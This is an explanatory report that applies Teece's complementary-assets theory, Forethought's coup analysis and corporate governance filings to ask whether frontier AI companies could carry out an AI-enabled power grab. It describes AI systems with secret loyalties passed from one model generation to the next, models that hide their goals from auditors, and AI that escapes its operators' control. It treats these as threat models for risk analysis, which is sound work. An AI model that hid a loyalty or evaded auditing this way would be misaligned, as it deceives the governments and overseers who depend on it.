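# Do frontier AI companies already hold the assets a power grab would need?

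## The question and its terms

An AI-enabled power grab is the seizure of political power by a small group that relies on artificial intelligence for much of the work that soldiers, officials and supporters would otherwise have to do. The main concern is that leaders now have to persuade the people they rely on that the work is at least acceptable, while a leader with a large enough AI workforce might not have to persuade anybody. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile from the research and careers-advice organization 80,000 Hours, illustrates how many people large undertakings can require with the examples of the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon, which takes 1.5 million to run.

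As 80,000 Hours concedes, having a capable model is not enough to take control of a country, and people disagree about how much more it would take. Some argue that whoever holds a private lead in AI could turn it into power only with money, data centers, a way to reach the public, access to officials and, in the end, armed force. These take years to build, they say, so a group with only a model would get stuck or be noticed. Others accept that this may be true of a small group but argue that it doesn't fit the leading AI companies, which have already built many of these things for commercial reasons.

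Published arguments about companies and states often concern something other than the assets companies hold today. *Could a company overpower nations*, a post on the AI risk blog Planned Obsolescence, bases its worry on the speed of AI progress. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another in capability. If AI systems begin to do AI research themselves, a lead of a few months could become a very large one, and the police and the army might come to depend on one company for protection against that company's own AI. This argument doesn't require the company to own satellites or a social network. On the sceptical side, *AI researchers don't understand the state*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticizes people who treat the future of AI as a contest among companies in which governments are only background. A company that wanted to stop everyone else from building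 dangerous AI would have to gain control of every government on Earth, and the essay offers no reason to think that governments would let it. The companies' current assets are a separate matter from a future lead or the resistance of states, and they are easier to check.

### Power grabs, insiders and outsiders

A power grab means gaining control over a state, or power that its institutions cannot check, by illegitimate means. It can happen suddenly, as in a military coup, or gradually. 80,000 Hours illustrates the gradual kind with an invented company, Apex AI. The US government puts all American AI development under a council, and Apex secures three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analytics and AI advisers. Within a few years, Apex's systems draft most of the proposals and filter what the other members see, while covertly favoring Apex. The executives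 could seize the council outright, but they don't need to. The example is not evidence of how likely this is, but it shows that a power grab can be hard to identify, because most of the steps look like ordinary business and the illegitimate part, steering the council's advice, is hidden. Wealth and lobbying within the law are not a power grab in this sense, though they may provide the means for one.

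A frontier AI company is a firm that trains the most capable general AI models, together with any parent firm. An insider is a person whose position in such a company gives real authority over its models, money or staff, above all a founder or chief executive. A junior engineer is not an insider in this sense. A chief executive could, for example, have a model secretly trained to follow his orders while it appears to serve its users. Writers on the subject call this hidden disposition a secret loyalty.

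An outsider group is a few people with a powerful private AI model and no large company behind them. An example would be thieves who copied an AI lab's model and ran it on rented computers.

### Teece's theory and the EMI scanner

Economics has a precise version of the claim that an invention is not enough. In *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of his 1986 paper, David Teece sought to explain why firms that pioneer a product so often lose the profits to latecomers. Much of his answer concerns complementary assets, which are the other capabilities a firm must combine with an invention to earn anything from it, such as manufacturing, marketing and after-sales support.

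His leading case is the CT scanner, which builds cross-sectional images of the body from X-rays. EMI, a British company that sold phonograph records, films and electronics, invented it. In the late 1960s its engineer Godfrey Hounsfield displayed a scan of a pig's brain, and in 1973 the company brought the scanner to the United States. EMI lost its lead there within six years and had left the business by the eighth year.

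EMI's scanner was far more sophisticated than anything a hospital normally owned, so buyers needed extensive training and servicing. EMI could not provide these, could not easily contract for them and was slow to realize how much they mattered. General Electric (GE) and Technicare could already provide them, and both had experience selling medical equipment and the technical skill to build their own scanners. GE began taking orders in 1976. By 1978 Technicare had overtaken EMI, and GE quickly overtook Technicare. In October 1979 Hounsfield shared the Nobel Prize for the invention. That same year, the collapse of the scanner business forced EMI to accept a rescue by Thorn Electrical Industries, and GE later bought what remained of the scanner business.

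Other factors besides missing sales and service hurt EMI. Patents protected the scanner poorly, and once it was on the market, rivals could take it apart and copy its essential features. In 1977 the Carter administration began to require federal approval for purchases of expensive hospital equipment, which cut the market severely. Teece thought EMI could probably have found a partner such as Siemens. The case suggests that a lack of complementary assets hurts most when others can copy the invention and the inventor fails to make a deal.

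The harm from lacking an asset also depends on what kind of asset it is. Generic assets need no tailoring to the invention; a factory with ordinary equipment can make running shoes. An asset is specialized when the dependence between it and the invention runs one way, and cospecialized when it runs both ways, as with Mazda's rotary engine and the special repair shops it needed. A firm can usually rent generic assets, but it has more trouble contracting for the other kinds, because a partner must invest in something that loses its value if the relationship breaks down. *Profiting from innovation in the digital economy* (Teece, 2018) adds a more recent contrast. Every maker of mobile phones can use the cellular networks, whereas a hardware maker may have to supply its own operating system or depend on whoever does. For an outsider group, rented computing looks more like the cellular network,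 but an app that much of the public opens every day does not.

The theory also holds that an inventor with strong protection against copying has time to build or buy the missing assets without competing against imitators for them. In that respect, an outsider group with a secret and unmatched model would be in a better position than EMI was. But if the gap between leading developers is a few months, the protection would be short compared with the years that some of these assets are supposed to take to acquire.

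Teece's other point favors large companies. The IBM personal computer of 1981 had an ordinary architecture and standard components, but unlike EMI's product it was a great success. Teece attributed this to IBM's name, its access to shops and the software that other firms rushed to write for the machine. He observed that large firms are more likely to already have the relevant assets when a new product appears, so they can get more out of a modest technology. If this also holds for AI, an insider would not need the best model. A model about as good as its rivals', inside a company with money and reach, might be worth more than a better model outside one.

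### Complementary assets in generative AI

Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj (2024), in *Old Moats for New Models*, applied Teece's framework to generative AI, the family of systems that produce text, images and code. They predicted a market in the hands of a few firms. Patents and secrecy would not keep new entrants out for long, they argued, but established firms' control over complementary assets would. They picked out six:

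- the hardware and software for training models
- the capacity to run finished models for users
- safety and governance procedures
- benchmarks for measuring performance
- large stores of non-public training data
- data network effects, meaning that people's use of a model yields information that improves it

The list concerns profit, and some of the assets on it have little political use. A benchmark, for example, would not help anyone take over a ministry. Computing power is more directly useful, as is the capacity to run models at scale. Azoulay and colleagues connected that capacity with distribution, since Google, Microsoft and Meta can build their models into Chrome, Edge and WhatsApp and make them the default choice. When they wrote, Meta already planned to have 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2024, worth roughly $10 billion at retail prices.

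They also described the closest thing to a natural experiment on what happens when outsiders get a model. In early 2023 Meta began accepting requests for access to Llama, its language model. About a week later, on March 3, a downloadable copy appeared on the message board 4chan. It included the weights, which are the numbers that training produces and that a model needs to run. Within a month outside developers had produced many modified versions, and by the end of the year 30% of the new language models from startups and academic groups were built on Llama or its direct descendants. Yet the leak did not hinder the spread of proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It gave outsiders the model but not Meta's chips or users. This is evidence about commercial adoption by people who were not trying to seize power, and the model they copied was neither secret nor exclusive to them.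 Still, it suggests that a few people can acquire a model far more quickly than they can acquire a company.

Azoulay and colleagues acknowledged that complementary assets can lose their value as technology changes. Cheaper ways to adapt an existing model already reduce the computing that a newcomer needs, and the decisive assets may not exist yet. The economist Joshua Gans goes further. He expects some firm to win the AI economy but sees no reason to assume that today's assets will decide which. He recalled that in the 1990s many people, himself included, thought telecoms companies would clearly win the internet because they owned the lines into people's homes. Regulators worked hard to weaken the companies' control over those lines. The winner was mostly Google, which did not exist when the worry began and won by solving the biggest problem the internet had created, too much information.

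His objection is somewhat weaker when the goal is to take over a state, because what a government depends on (police, courts, taxes, an army, public consent) is well known, whereas nobody knew in 1994 what the winning internet product would be. He is still right to warn that a company may have many assets and lack the essential one.

### Where power differs from profit

Anyone who can pay can buy most commercial assets. EMI lacked a service organization, but it could have hired one, built one or shared another company's. States guard command of an army and the authority to make law, so nobody can buy them in the same way. Teece recognized that an inventor may be unable to get a specialized asset because someone has locked it up. He wrote that this can seldom be done without a government's cooperation but happens often, as when a state closes its market to a foreign inventor. That inventor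 can still earn something by licensing the invention to local firms. Someone attempting a power grab has no such fallback, because the government that controls the asset is also the target.

A government can also act against the company. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats formal seizure as the most extreme of a wide range of measures, which also includes custody of advanced models and decisions about their release. The US Department of War's confrontation with Anthropic in early 2026, over military use of AI, brought the issue into public view. But governments also depend on these companies, whereas a business rival rarely needs the firm it is trying to beat. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI balance of power*, the ability to develop new models and the knowledge of what they can do are found mainly inside the leading laboratories,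 so states can hardly do without them as partners.

Profit also comes in shares. EMI lost its market and went on collecting royalties. A failed coup pays no royalties, so a single missing asset, which in business might cost a firm some of its margin, could decide the whole outcome. (This applies less to a gradual power grab, where each step may bring some benefit of its own.)

Assets that depend on people's cooperation may stop working when someone misuses them. GE's service network functioned because hospitals, engineers and suppliers wanted the scanners to work. An AI company's staff, landlords, banks and customers cooperate on similar terms, and many of them could refuse, sue or talk to a reporter if an executive tried to use the company against the state. The theoretical dispute over bottlenecks is partly about whether AI could replace enough of them that their refusal wouldn't stop the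 executive. Some assets might survive misuse better than others. A secret loyalty in a widely used model, for instance, would work because users didn't know the model had changed.

Teece asked whether the firm has the asset, which this report calls the ownership test. In politics, two more tests apply. The command test is whether a few insiders can direct the asset without other people's consent, and the redirection test is whether it would still work once they turned it to an illegitimate end. A company with several thousand engineers on its payroll passes the ownership test for skilled labor, but it might fail the redirection test as soon as the engineers learned what the work was for.

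### The firms

Six companies matter most to this question. OpenAI and Anthropic are stand-alone laboratories, and the other four develop AI within corporate groups that also run other large businesses.

| Company | AI assistant | Place in a larger group | Other main businesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT | Stand-alone laboratory | Little outside AI |
| Anthropic | Claude | Stand-alone laboratory | Little outside AI |
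| Google | Gemini | Subsidiary of Alphabet | Search, YouTube, Android, cloud computing |
| Meta | Meta AI | AI teams inside the company | Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp |
| xAI with SpaceX | Grok | Part of SpaceX | Rockets, Starlink satellites, the social platform X |
| Microsoft | Copilot | AI teams inside the company | Windows, office software, cloud computing, LinkedIn |

"Stand-alone" describes mainly what a company contains, not who has invested in it. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), Amazon and Google each held a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offering price, and Alphabet and Microsoft took part in a private share sale alongside the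 offering. Two of the larger groups in the table therefore own part of a competing laboratory. A laboratory without a parent can also raise money on the scale of a conglomerate. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic's offering raised $81.3 billion, compared with the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June.

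## The theoretical arguments for and against insider advantage

### The bottleneck argument

Put as strongly as possible, the bottleneck argument is that a group with a very capable model would still need seven other things to take over a state:

- capital, to pay for everything else
- computing power, since a model does no work until it runs on chips, and more chips mean more copies working at once
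- skilled people, to keep the systems going and do whatever the model does badly
- distribution, meaning products through which the model reaches the public, businesses and officials
- legal authority, because courts, banks and ministries act on the orders of people who hold an office
- physical industry, because even a perfect design for a machine needs a factory, materials and time
- force, to make people obey and to survive an attempt to stop the takeover

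The argument holds even if each of these can be obtained, because the group needs most of them at once. The slowest one to get determines how long the group takes, so a model that makes fundraising ten times faster saves little time if the factory still takes three years. Each new purchase or recruit also gives someone another chance to notice.

Even people who expect very fast AI progress accept part of this. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that AI will drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade, but expects smaller gains in fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development. Official timetables also cause delays. In the United States, the key meeting on emergency approval of the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine took place almost a month after the companies had their trial results, possibly because the Food and Drug Administration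 must give at least 15 days' notice of such meetings.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader version of the case. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they divide the path from a new capability to its effects on society into four stages. Developers improve a model, they build products with it, users learn to work with the products, and organizations and laws adapt. Many of the limits on the speed of this process lie outside the AI system, so they don't expect even an AI that improves its own design to overcome them. In his slides for a World Bank conference, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects the transformative effects to take decades.

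Part of Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence is that people can have access to a capability and still not use it. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, less than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. Institutions can be even slower. Air traffic control relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks are now obvious. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems learn to improve themselves.

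Their argument is about ordinary adoption, though. A hospital takes years to change how it works because it has to satisfy patients, insurers and regulators. A chief executive who privately uses a model to plan, hack or write code doesn't have to wait for any of them. Slow diffusion is a serious obstacle to a plan that depends on the army or the civil service adopting a company's systems, but much less of an obstacle to what a few people do with a model inside the company.

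Legal authority and force also differ from the rest of the list because the government that holds them can fight back. *AI researchers don't understand the state*, the 2026 essay, argues against treating governments as "part of the scenery". It finds this mistake even in the career choices of researchers who join the company they consider most responsible so that the "good guys" will win the race. The essay considers a company that must overcome every government on Earth, but most power grabs would have to overcome only one.

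### The three risk factors

The main statement of the opposing case is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote for the research institute Forethought. They think leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the people most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup. They identify three risk factors: AI workforces loyal to one leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to capabilities that would help with a coup.

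A loyal AI workforce would replace the people who might refuse an order. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar imagine an AI company that builds a system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want it to have ethical limits too, but managers overrule them, arguing that these would harm productivity. Nobody has to be planning a coup for the company to make this decision, but the system will now carry out instructions that are unethical but legal, which in this scenario include hiding a loyalty in the next generation of models.

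A chief executive could tell the company's internal AI systems to make the next model secretly loyal to him. That model could do the same to its successor, and so on, until a government or an army buys one of the later models. The buyer might test it carefully and find nothing, because the company's AI is better than the auditors' AI. Researchers had already built models that hid their goals until they could act on them, but Forethought considered it very difficult in 2025 to give a prominent model hidden goals without anyone noticing.

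Davidson described further difficulties in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an August 2025 podcast interview. Someone might invent a better test five years later and run it on a stored copy of the old model, or find the records of its training data. He thought a head of state would have an easier time in this respect, because a president can openly demand AI that obeys him and claim this is legitimate, whereas a company has to hide what it is doing.

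Companies have the advantage of exclusive access to their own models, often for months before release. Employees can usually try these models, but Forethought expects companies to restrict access as capabilities become more dangerous. The restrictions may not apply to the chief executive, who could ask for unmonitored access on the grounds that it makes him more productive or reduces legal liability. Senior people also influence how computing power is allocated, so they could direct more of it to their own projects.

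Loyal workforces and secret loyalties are most dangerous once governments and armies have deployed the AI, so the point about slow diffusion applies to both. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar accepted that military procurement can be very slow but found this worrying, because an army that rarely adopts new technology has little practice in vetting it, and a crisis might force it to adopt a lot at once. The danger from exclusive access depends less on what governments buy. Forethought suggests that people who had it could build weapons in secret, or get exceptionally good advice on strategy, propaganda and loopholes in the constitution.

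All of this assumes AI far beyond the systems of April 2025, when the report came out. This AI would outperform the best human experts at tasks such as weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and could run robots to replace soldiers and manual workers. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI project could run 1 to 10 billion copies of a system equivalent to a human worker. Each would work about five times as many hours as a person, making them equivalent to 5 to 50 billion workers. The figure holds only if each copy needs no more computation than a human brain. For physical work, Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, which could fall below $1 with mass production, though robots would also have to become much more capable. AI has improved a good deal since 2025, but no company has a workforce like this, so the report is more useful for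 understanding what an executive might do with such AI than what anyone could do now.

### A lead of a few months

Writing on Planned Obsolescence in 2026, Ajeya Cotra argued that a lead of months could make the state dependent on one company. Her argument begins with defense. She expects defenders to need AI against attackers who have it, just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. AI systems can already find so many vulnerabilities in important software that developers need AI to patch them fast enough. Later, auditors might need AI to catch AI-assisted fraud, and police might need drones to prevent murders by drone.

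A company far ahead of its rivals could then sell the government AI that obeys the chief executive, which Cotra compares to having foreign double agents run the state. Or it could sell nothing and use its AI to develop weapons. She is interested in having governments require companies to sell any model they use internally, and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. A third party would have to check both. She is more doubtful about trying to keep several companies level, because a tighter race leaves less room for making AI safe.

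Whether a small lead becomes a large one depends on whether growth is faster than exponential. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates this with a toy model in which an economy's size at time t is e^(t^n). Group A follows the same curve as group B but is ahead by a fixed time c, so A's economy is e^((t+c)^n − t^n) times as large as B's. If n = 1, growth is exponential and the ratio is constant at e^c. If n = 2 and c = 1, the ratio is e^(2t+1), so A's economy is about 20 times as large as B's at t = 1 and about 150 times as large at t = 2, even though A's lead in time hasn't changed. The model can't be used to predict whether growth will accelerate like this or for how long, and B could shorten the delay by copying A.

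Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, disputes another step. He finds it plausible that fully automating AI research would lead to very rapid gains, but denies that this is enough for superintelligence in every field. Davidson's comments on AXRP support this view. He expected strategic planning to come later because an AI can get quick, automatic feedback on its code or mathematics, but not on a political plan. A company with a huge lead in software might therefore still have an AI that helps a lot with hacking but much less with managing a parliament.

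### Economic dominance without a coup

Hadshar puts more weight than Davidson on money. She told 80,000 Hours that a billionaire who wants a lot of work done today has to find people with the right skills who are willing to do it. Organizations become inefficient beyond a certain size, and new workers take a long time to grow up. With AI that could do any kind of job, the billionaire would only have to pay for more computing power. Wealth would buy labor much more easily than it does now, and the labor would bring in more wealth. She acknowledged that a shortage of chips could slow this.

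In the most extreme version, one company or country grows until it accounts for 99% of the world's production. She thinks this would require a very large acceleration in AI progress. Currently, no company earns as much as 1% of global GDP, according to the 80,000 Hours problem profile.

A milder version of the argument concerns tax revenue. Countries that live off oil or diamonds are often undemocratic, perhaps because their governments don't need the people's work or taxes, and money from AI companies might have the same effect. Norway, however, has both oil and a healthy democracy. Hadshar suggested this may be because it had strong institutions before the oil money arrived, or because it depends on oil less. She put oil's share of revenue at roughly 30% in Norway, 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea. If the second explanation is right, strong institutions might not protect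 a country that gets nearly all its revenue from AI.

Elections would continue in Hadshar's scenario. But the parties would use AI from big technology companies to help choose candidates, the AI would favor people who approved of those companies, and the candidates would compete over who could offer the most generous handouts. This would become a power grab if someone secretly rigged the systems that select candidates. An outsider group couldn't take this route without first becoming a large company. She also said that she wouldn't be very concerned about extreme concentration of power if AI stayed at its current level.

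### Why owning an asset proves little

None of these writers uses the ownership, command and redirection tests, but an exchange in the AXRP interview shows why they are needed. The host, Daniel Filan, asked whether an arms manufacturer had ever decided to stage a coup with its fighter planes. Davidson didn't know of a case. Weapons need soldiers to use them, and the military trains those soldiers, who are strongly committed to the rule of law. Countries also buy from several manufacturers, so the companies would have to conspire. A manufacturer that owns fighter planes therefore passes the ownership test but fails the redirection test. Davidson thought AI could remove both obstacles, since autonomous weapons wouldn't need soldiers and the market might shrink to between one and three suppliers.

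Command can also be separate from ownership. A company might own an enormous data center that its chief executive can't use for a private project without engineers and accountants finding out. An executive who owns few shares may still decide every day what thousands of people work on. Redirection is harder to judge than ownership or command because nobody is known to have tried it with most of these assets, so the evidence has to come from lawful uses, accidents and experiments.

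### Five outsiders and five insiders

Suppose that five outsiders and a chief executive's circle of five have the same model on the same day. A theft could bring this about, and so could Cotra's proposal that companies sell every model they use internally. The circle consists of the chief executive and the heads of finance, data centers, final training and safety testing. (Davidson thought that plotters would ideally want both the people who shape a model's behavior and the people who check it, although the shapers could manage alone if they had access to the checkers' code.)

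| Asset | Five outsiders | Chief executive's circle | Who might stop the circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | What they can earn, borrow or steal | The company's cash and credit | Directors, auditors, lenders |
| Computing power | Rented machines | The company's data centers and long-term contracts | Engineers, landlords |
| Skilled people | Themselves and a few recruits | The company's employees | The employees themselves |
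| Distribution | None until they launch a product | Existing users and business customers | Staff who review changes, outside researchers |
| Legal authority | None | None over the state, but better access to officials | Courts, ministers, legislators |
| Physical industry | What they can order from suppliers | Supply contracts, and factories in some parent groups | Suppliers, inspectors |
| Force | None | None beyond private guards | Police, army |

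The two groups differ most in capital, computing power and distribution. They hardly differ in legal authority and force, because neither holds public office or commands an army. The circle may more easily influence people who do, through contracts or personal connections, but it would still have to act through them.

Insiders and outsiders wouldn't have equally good models for long. The company has the researchers and computing power to train a successor, so within months the insiders might have a better model while the outsiders still had their old copy. If the outsiders had stolen that copy, the company would still have the same model and could use it to look for them.

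Being inside an AI company makes it easier for the circle to hide its plans from people outside the company but harder to hide them from colleagues. Nobody is surprised when an AI company buys a great many chips or asks to meet a minister, whereas an unknown group that did so would attract questions. Five outsiders who trust one another have no colleagues to deceive, while the circle works among people who might come across a strange training run and would understand what it was for. How much these colleagues could do about it depends on each company's rules and contracts, which the theory doesn't cover.

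### Does AI replace missing assets or multiply existing ones?

If advanced AI could replace missing assets, outsiders would benefit most because they lack the most. The model could do the work of engineers, accountants and lawyers, and earn outsiders the money they lack. If AI instead mainly multiplies what its user already has, AI companies have the advantage.

AI can replace skilled workers, but it also makes computing power matter more, because every copy needs chips. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the outsiders can afford to run 1,000 copies of an AI that can do an engineer's job, and the circle can divert enough of the company's computing power to run 1 million. Before AI could do the work, each group had five people it could trust with a crime, because most of the company's employees would have refused to help. Afterwards the outsiders have about 1,000 obedient workers and the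 circle has about 1 million. Both groups are far stronger, because AI makes up for the outsiders' missing staff and the circle's disloyal staff, but the circle now has about a thousand times as many workers as the outsiders.

A larger workforce isn't always much more useful. If 1,000 copies of an AI are enough to find a way into a computer network, another 999,000 add little. The advantage would be greater in work where output grows with the number of workers, such as monitoring millions of people or running a large part of the economy.

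The 80,000 Hours profile similarly argues that groups with capital and access to the best systems would gain most. It also mentions developments that could narrow the gap. Progress might come to depend less on expensive training, which would let more companies reach the frontier, and competition between them might give ordinary customers smarter and smarter models.

Legal authority is the hardest asset to replace. Davidson pointed out that people outside a government body could have their own AI analyze its decisions and make recommendations, but that AI would have no legal power to act. A court order, however well drafted, still needs a judge to issue it. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) criticize writers who expect artificial general intelligence to remove what is wrong with human institutions and leave only progress. The same criticism applies to the idea that a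 model could replace courts and ministries. But company insiders have no legal authority to multiply either, so they, like outsiders, would have to persuade, deceive or displace the people who hold it.

For physical industry, the replacement view depends on how capable one expects superintelligence to be. Davidson described a scenario in which a small group of automated factories quickly makes weapons powerful enough for a coup. Someone would have to obtain those factories, and Davidson acknowledged that the scenario relies on "sci-fi-esque" claims about what AI could achieve.

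Both views assume that the people who run the AI stay in control of it. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, doubts this. In issue 435 of his newsletter *Import AI*, Clark (2025) summarized Aguirre's argument that AI gives people power while it is a tool but absorbs power as it becomes more general and autonomous. A chief executive who replaced every disobedient employee with AI might then no longer be in charge. Filan suggested to Davidson that this risk should deter a corporate coup, since an executive with a comfortable life might not accept even a 5% chance that the AI was secretly pursuing its own goals. Davidson replied that a company willing to release the model would already have accepted that risk. He conceded that plotters would probably have to deploy their AI faster than other companies did, so fear of losing control might still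 deter some of them.

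## Charters and filings: who can command each company

Who can dismiss whom determines whether a chief executive's colleagues could overrule him. In a typical American company, shareholders elect the directors, the directors appoint the chief executive, and the chief executive directs the staff. A majority shareholder can't give an engineer orders, but he can replace directors who won't do what he wants. If he is also the chief executive, nobody in the company is above him.

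### How super-voting shares work

A super-voting share carries more than one vote, which lets a founder sell most of a company and still control it. Suppose a company has 100 shares. The founder owns 13 of them, with ten votes each, and other people own 87, with one vote each. The founder has 13% of the equity but 130 of the 217 votes, or about 60%.

If a founder owns a fraction f of the shares, with k votes each, and everyone else's shares carry one vote, the founder has kf/(kf + 1 − f) of the votes. With ten votes a share, the founder keeps a majority as long as he owns more than one eleventh of the shares, or about 9.1%.

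Mark Zuckerberg's position at Meta closely matches the example. On April 1, 2026, he held 99.8% of the ten-vote Class B shares and 60.8% of all votes, according to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026). Trusts and companies own most of these shares on paper, but he alone decides how to vote them. *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, a shareholder proposal on the website of the investor network PRI, put his holding at roughly 13% of the equity.

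Other shareholders have objected, without effect. At Meta's 2026 meeting, a proposal on the dual-class structure got 26.5% of the vote, according to *Meta AGM Results*. If Zuckerberg voted all his shares against it, more than two-thirds of the other votes were in favor. The board had opposed the proposal, arguing that the structure lets directors and managers focus on the long term. Meta counts 11 of its 12 directors as independent. They could dismiss Zuckerberg as chief executive, but they come up for election every year and his votes decide the result.

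### Founder control at Alphabet and SpaceX

Google's two founders share control of its parent company, Alphabet. Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) reports that Larry Page held 27.4% of the votes and Sergey Brin 25.3% as of April 6, 2026. Their combined 52.7% lets them outvote everyone else if they agree, but if they disagree, the other shareholders decide. Alphabet can also issue more Class C shares, which carry no votes, without weakening the founders' control.

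Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, has less than 1% of the votes. He can give orders to Google's staff every day, but the board can dismiss him. The founders, Page and Brin, can change the board, but to get something done inside Google they would have to go through its managers or take executive jobs themselves.

Elon Musk has more control over SpaceX than Zuckerberg has over Meta. SpaceX acquired xAI on February 2, 2026, so his votes in SpaceX also give him control of xAI. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on June 1 for its stock listing, describes the two classes of shares it would have after the offering. Class B shares carry ten votes each, and their holders also elect a majority of the board by themselves. Musk would hold about 82.4% of all votes after the offering, according to a later amendment, SpaceX's *S-1/A*. That is enough to elect or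 remove most of the board, as Fortune (2026) noted.

Only SpaceX's Class B shareholders can remove Musk as chief executive or chairman, and he controls their vote, according to the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*. Lucian Bebchuk, a law professor at Harvard, called this provision "not common", because boards usually keep the formal power to dismiss a chief executive. Meta's directors, for example, could dismiss Zuckerberg, although he could then replace them.

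Microsoft's ordinary shares carry one vote each and no shareholder has a majority, so the board can dismiss the chief executive, Satya Nadella, without anyone else's consent.

### OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023

On paper, OpenAI's directors had more power over their chief executive in 2023 than Meta's directors have now. OpenAI was a nonprofit that controlled a business. Investors in the business couldn't vote on who ran it, and the nonprofit's directors chose their own successors. The six directors were Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president and chair; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three people from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

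On Friday, November 17, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman. In their public statement they wrote that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but they gave no examples. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned from the company the same day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board, learned of the dismissal only shortly before the public did.

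Toner gave a fuller explanation in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman hadn't told the directors he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had given them inaccurate information about safety procedures. Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had written a 52-page memo for the outside directors, accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. The staff might have reacted differently if they had known this in November 2023.

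Talks over the weekend about bringing Altman back failed. On Sunday night the board hired Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, as interim chief executive in place of Murati. Within hours, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research team.

On Monday, OpenAI employees sent the board a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless all the directors resigned and Altman and Brockman returned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Murati and Sutskever. Sutskever said publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions.

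On November 21, OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return as chief executive. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, joined as chair, and Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined as a member. Altman did not rejoin the board until March 2024, after the law firm WilmerHale had finished a review. The firm concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required it to dismiss him. It also concluded that the board had not dismissed him because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances.

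The directors had the legal authority to dismiss Altman, and nobody else had the authority to reverse their decision. They gave in because almost all the staff might otherwise have left. The employees' threat to leave was credible because Microsoft could pay them, had data centers for them to use, and already had rights to much of OpenAI's technology. The employees also had money at stake, because a planned share sale at a valuation of about $86 billion would have let them sell some of their shares. It's therefore hard to tell how much their letter reflected loyalty to Altman, financial interest, or anger at a board that wouldn't explain itself.

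The episode is only partly reassuring about the risk of a power grab. If employees can defeat a board by threatening to leave, they could probably also defeat a chief executive who ordered them to do something outrageous. But here they used that power to protect a chief executive from the board that was supposed to oversee him. A chief executive secretly planning a power grab might get the same support if his staff thought he had been dismissed over an ordinary quarrel. Threats to leave would also matter less to a board or a chief executive if AI could do most of the employees' work.

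### The OpenAI Foundation

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a structure that would end the nonprofit's control of the company. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters. Both officials supervise charities in their states. They agreed not to oppose a revised plan, which OpenAI completed on October 28, 2025.

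The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. The Foundation received about 26% of the company and Microsoft about 27%, with employees and other investors holding the rest. The Foundation's control comes from special voting rights, so it doesn't need a majority of the shares. The attorneys general obtained several conditions:

- The Foundation alone appoints the directors of OpenAI Group, and it can remove them.
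- On safety and security questions, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of making sure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's safety and security committee can require changes to a model or stop its release, even if the company's own risk rules would allow it.
- The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's. He can attend the company's board meetings and see the information its directors receive.
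- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, had to be people who were not also directors of the company.
- The company must give the authorities advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

Altman therefore answers to two boards. The company's directors can overrule or dismiss him, and the Foundation can replace them if they won't. But when the new structure took effect, the two boards were nearly identical. Altman sat on both, and the only Foundation director who wasn't also a director of the company was Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chaired the safety committee. The Foundation adds little oversight if its board consists of the same people. Its directors also choose their own successors, as the old board did, so no shareholder or member of the public can vote them out.

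The committee's power to stop a release would be useful against a chief executive who wanted to release a model with a secret loyalty, if the committee found out about it. It might be less useful against one who was misusing an unreleased model, since there would be no release to stop.

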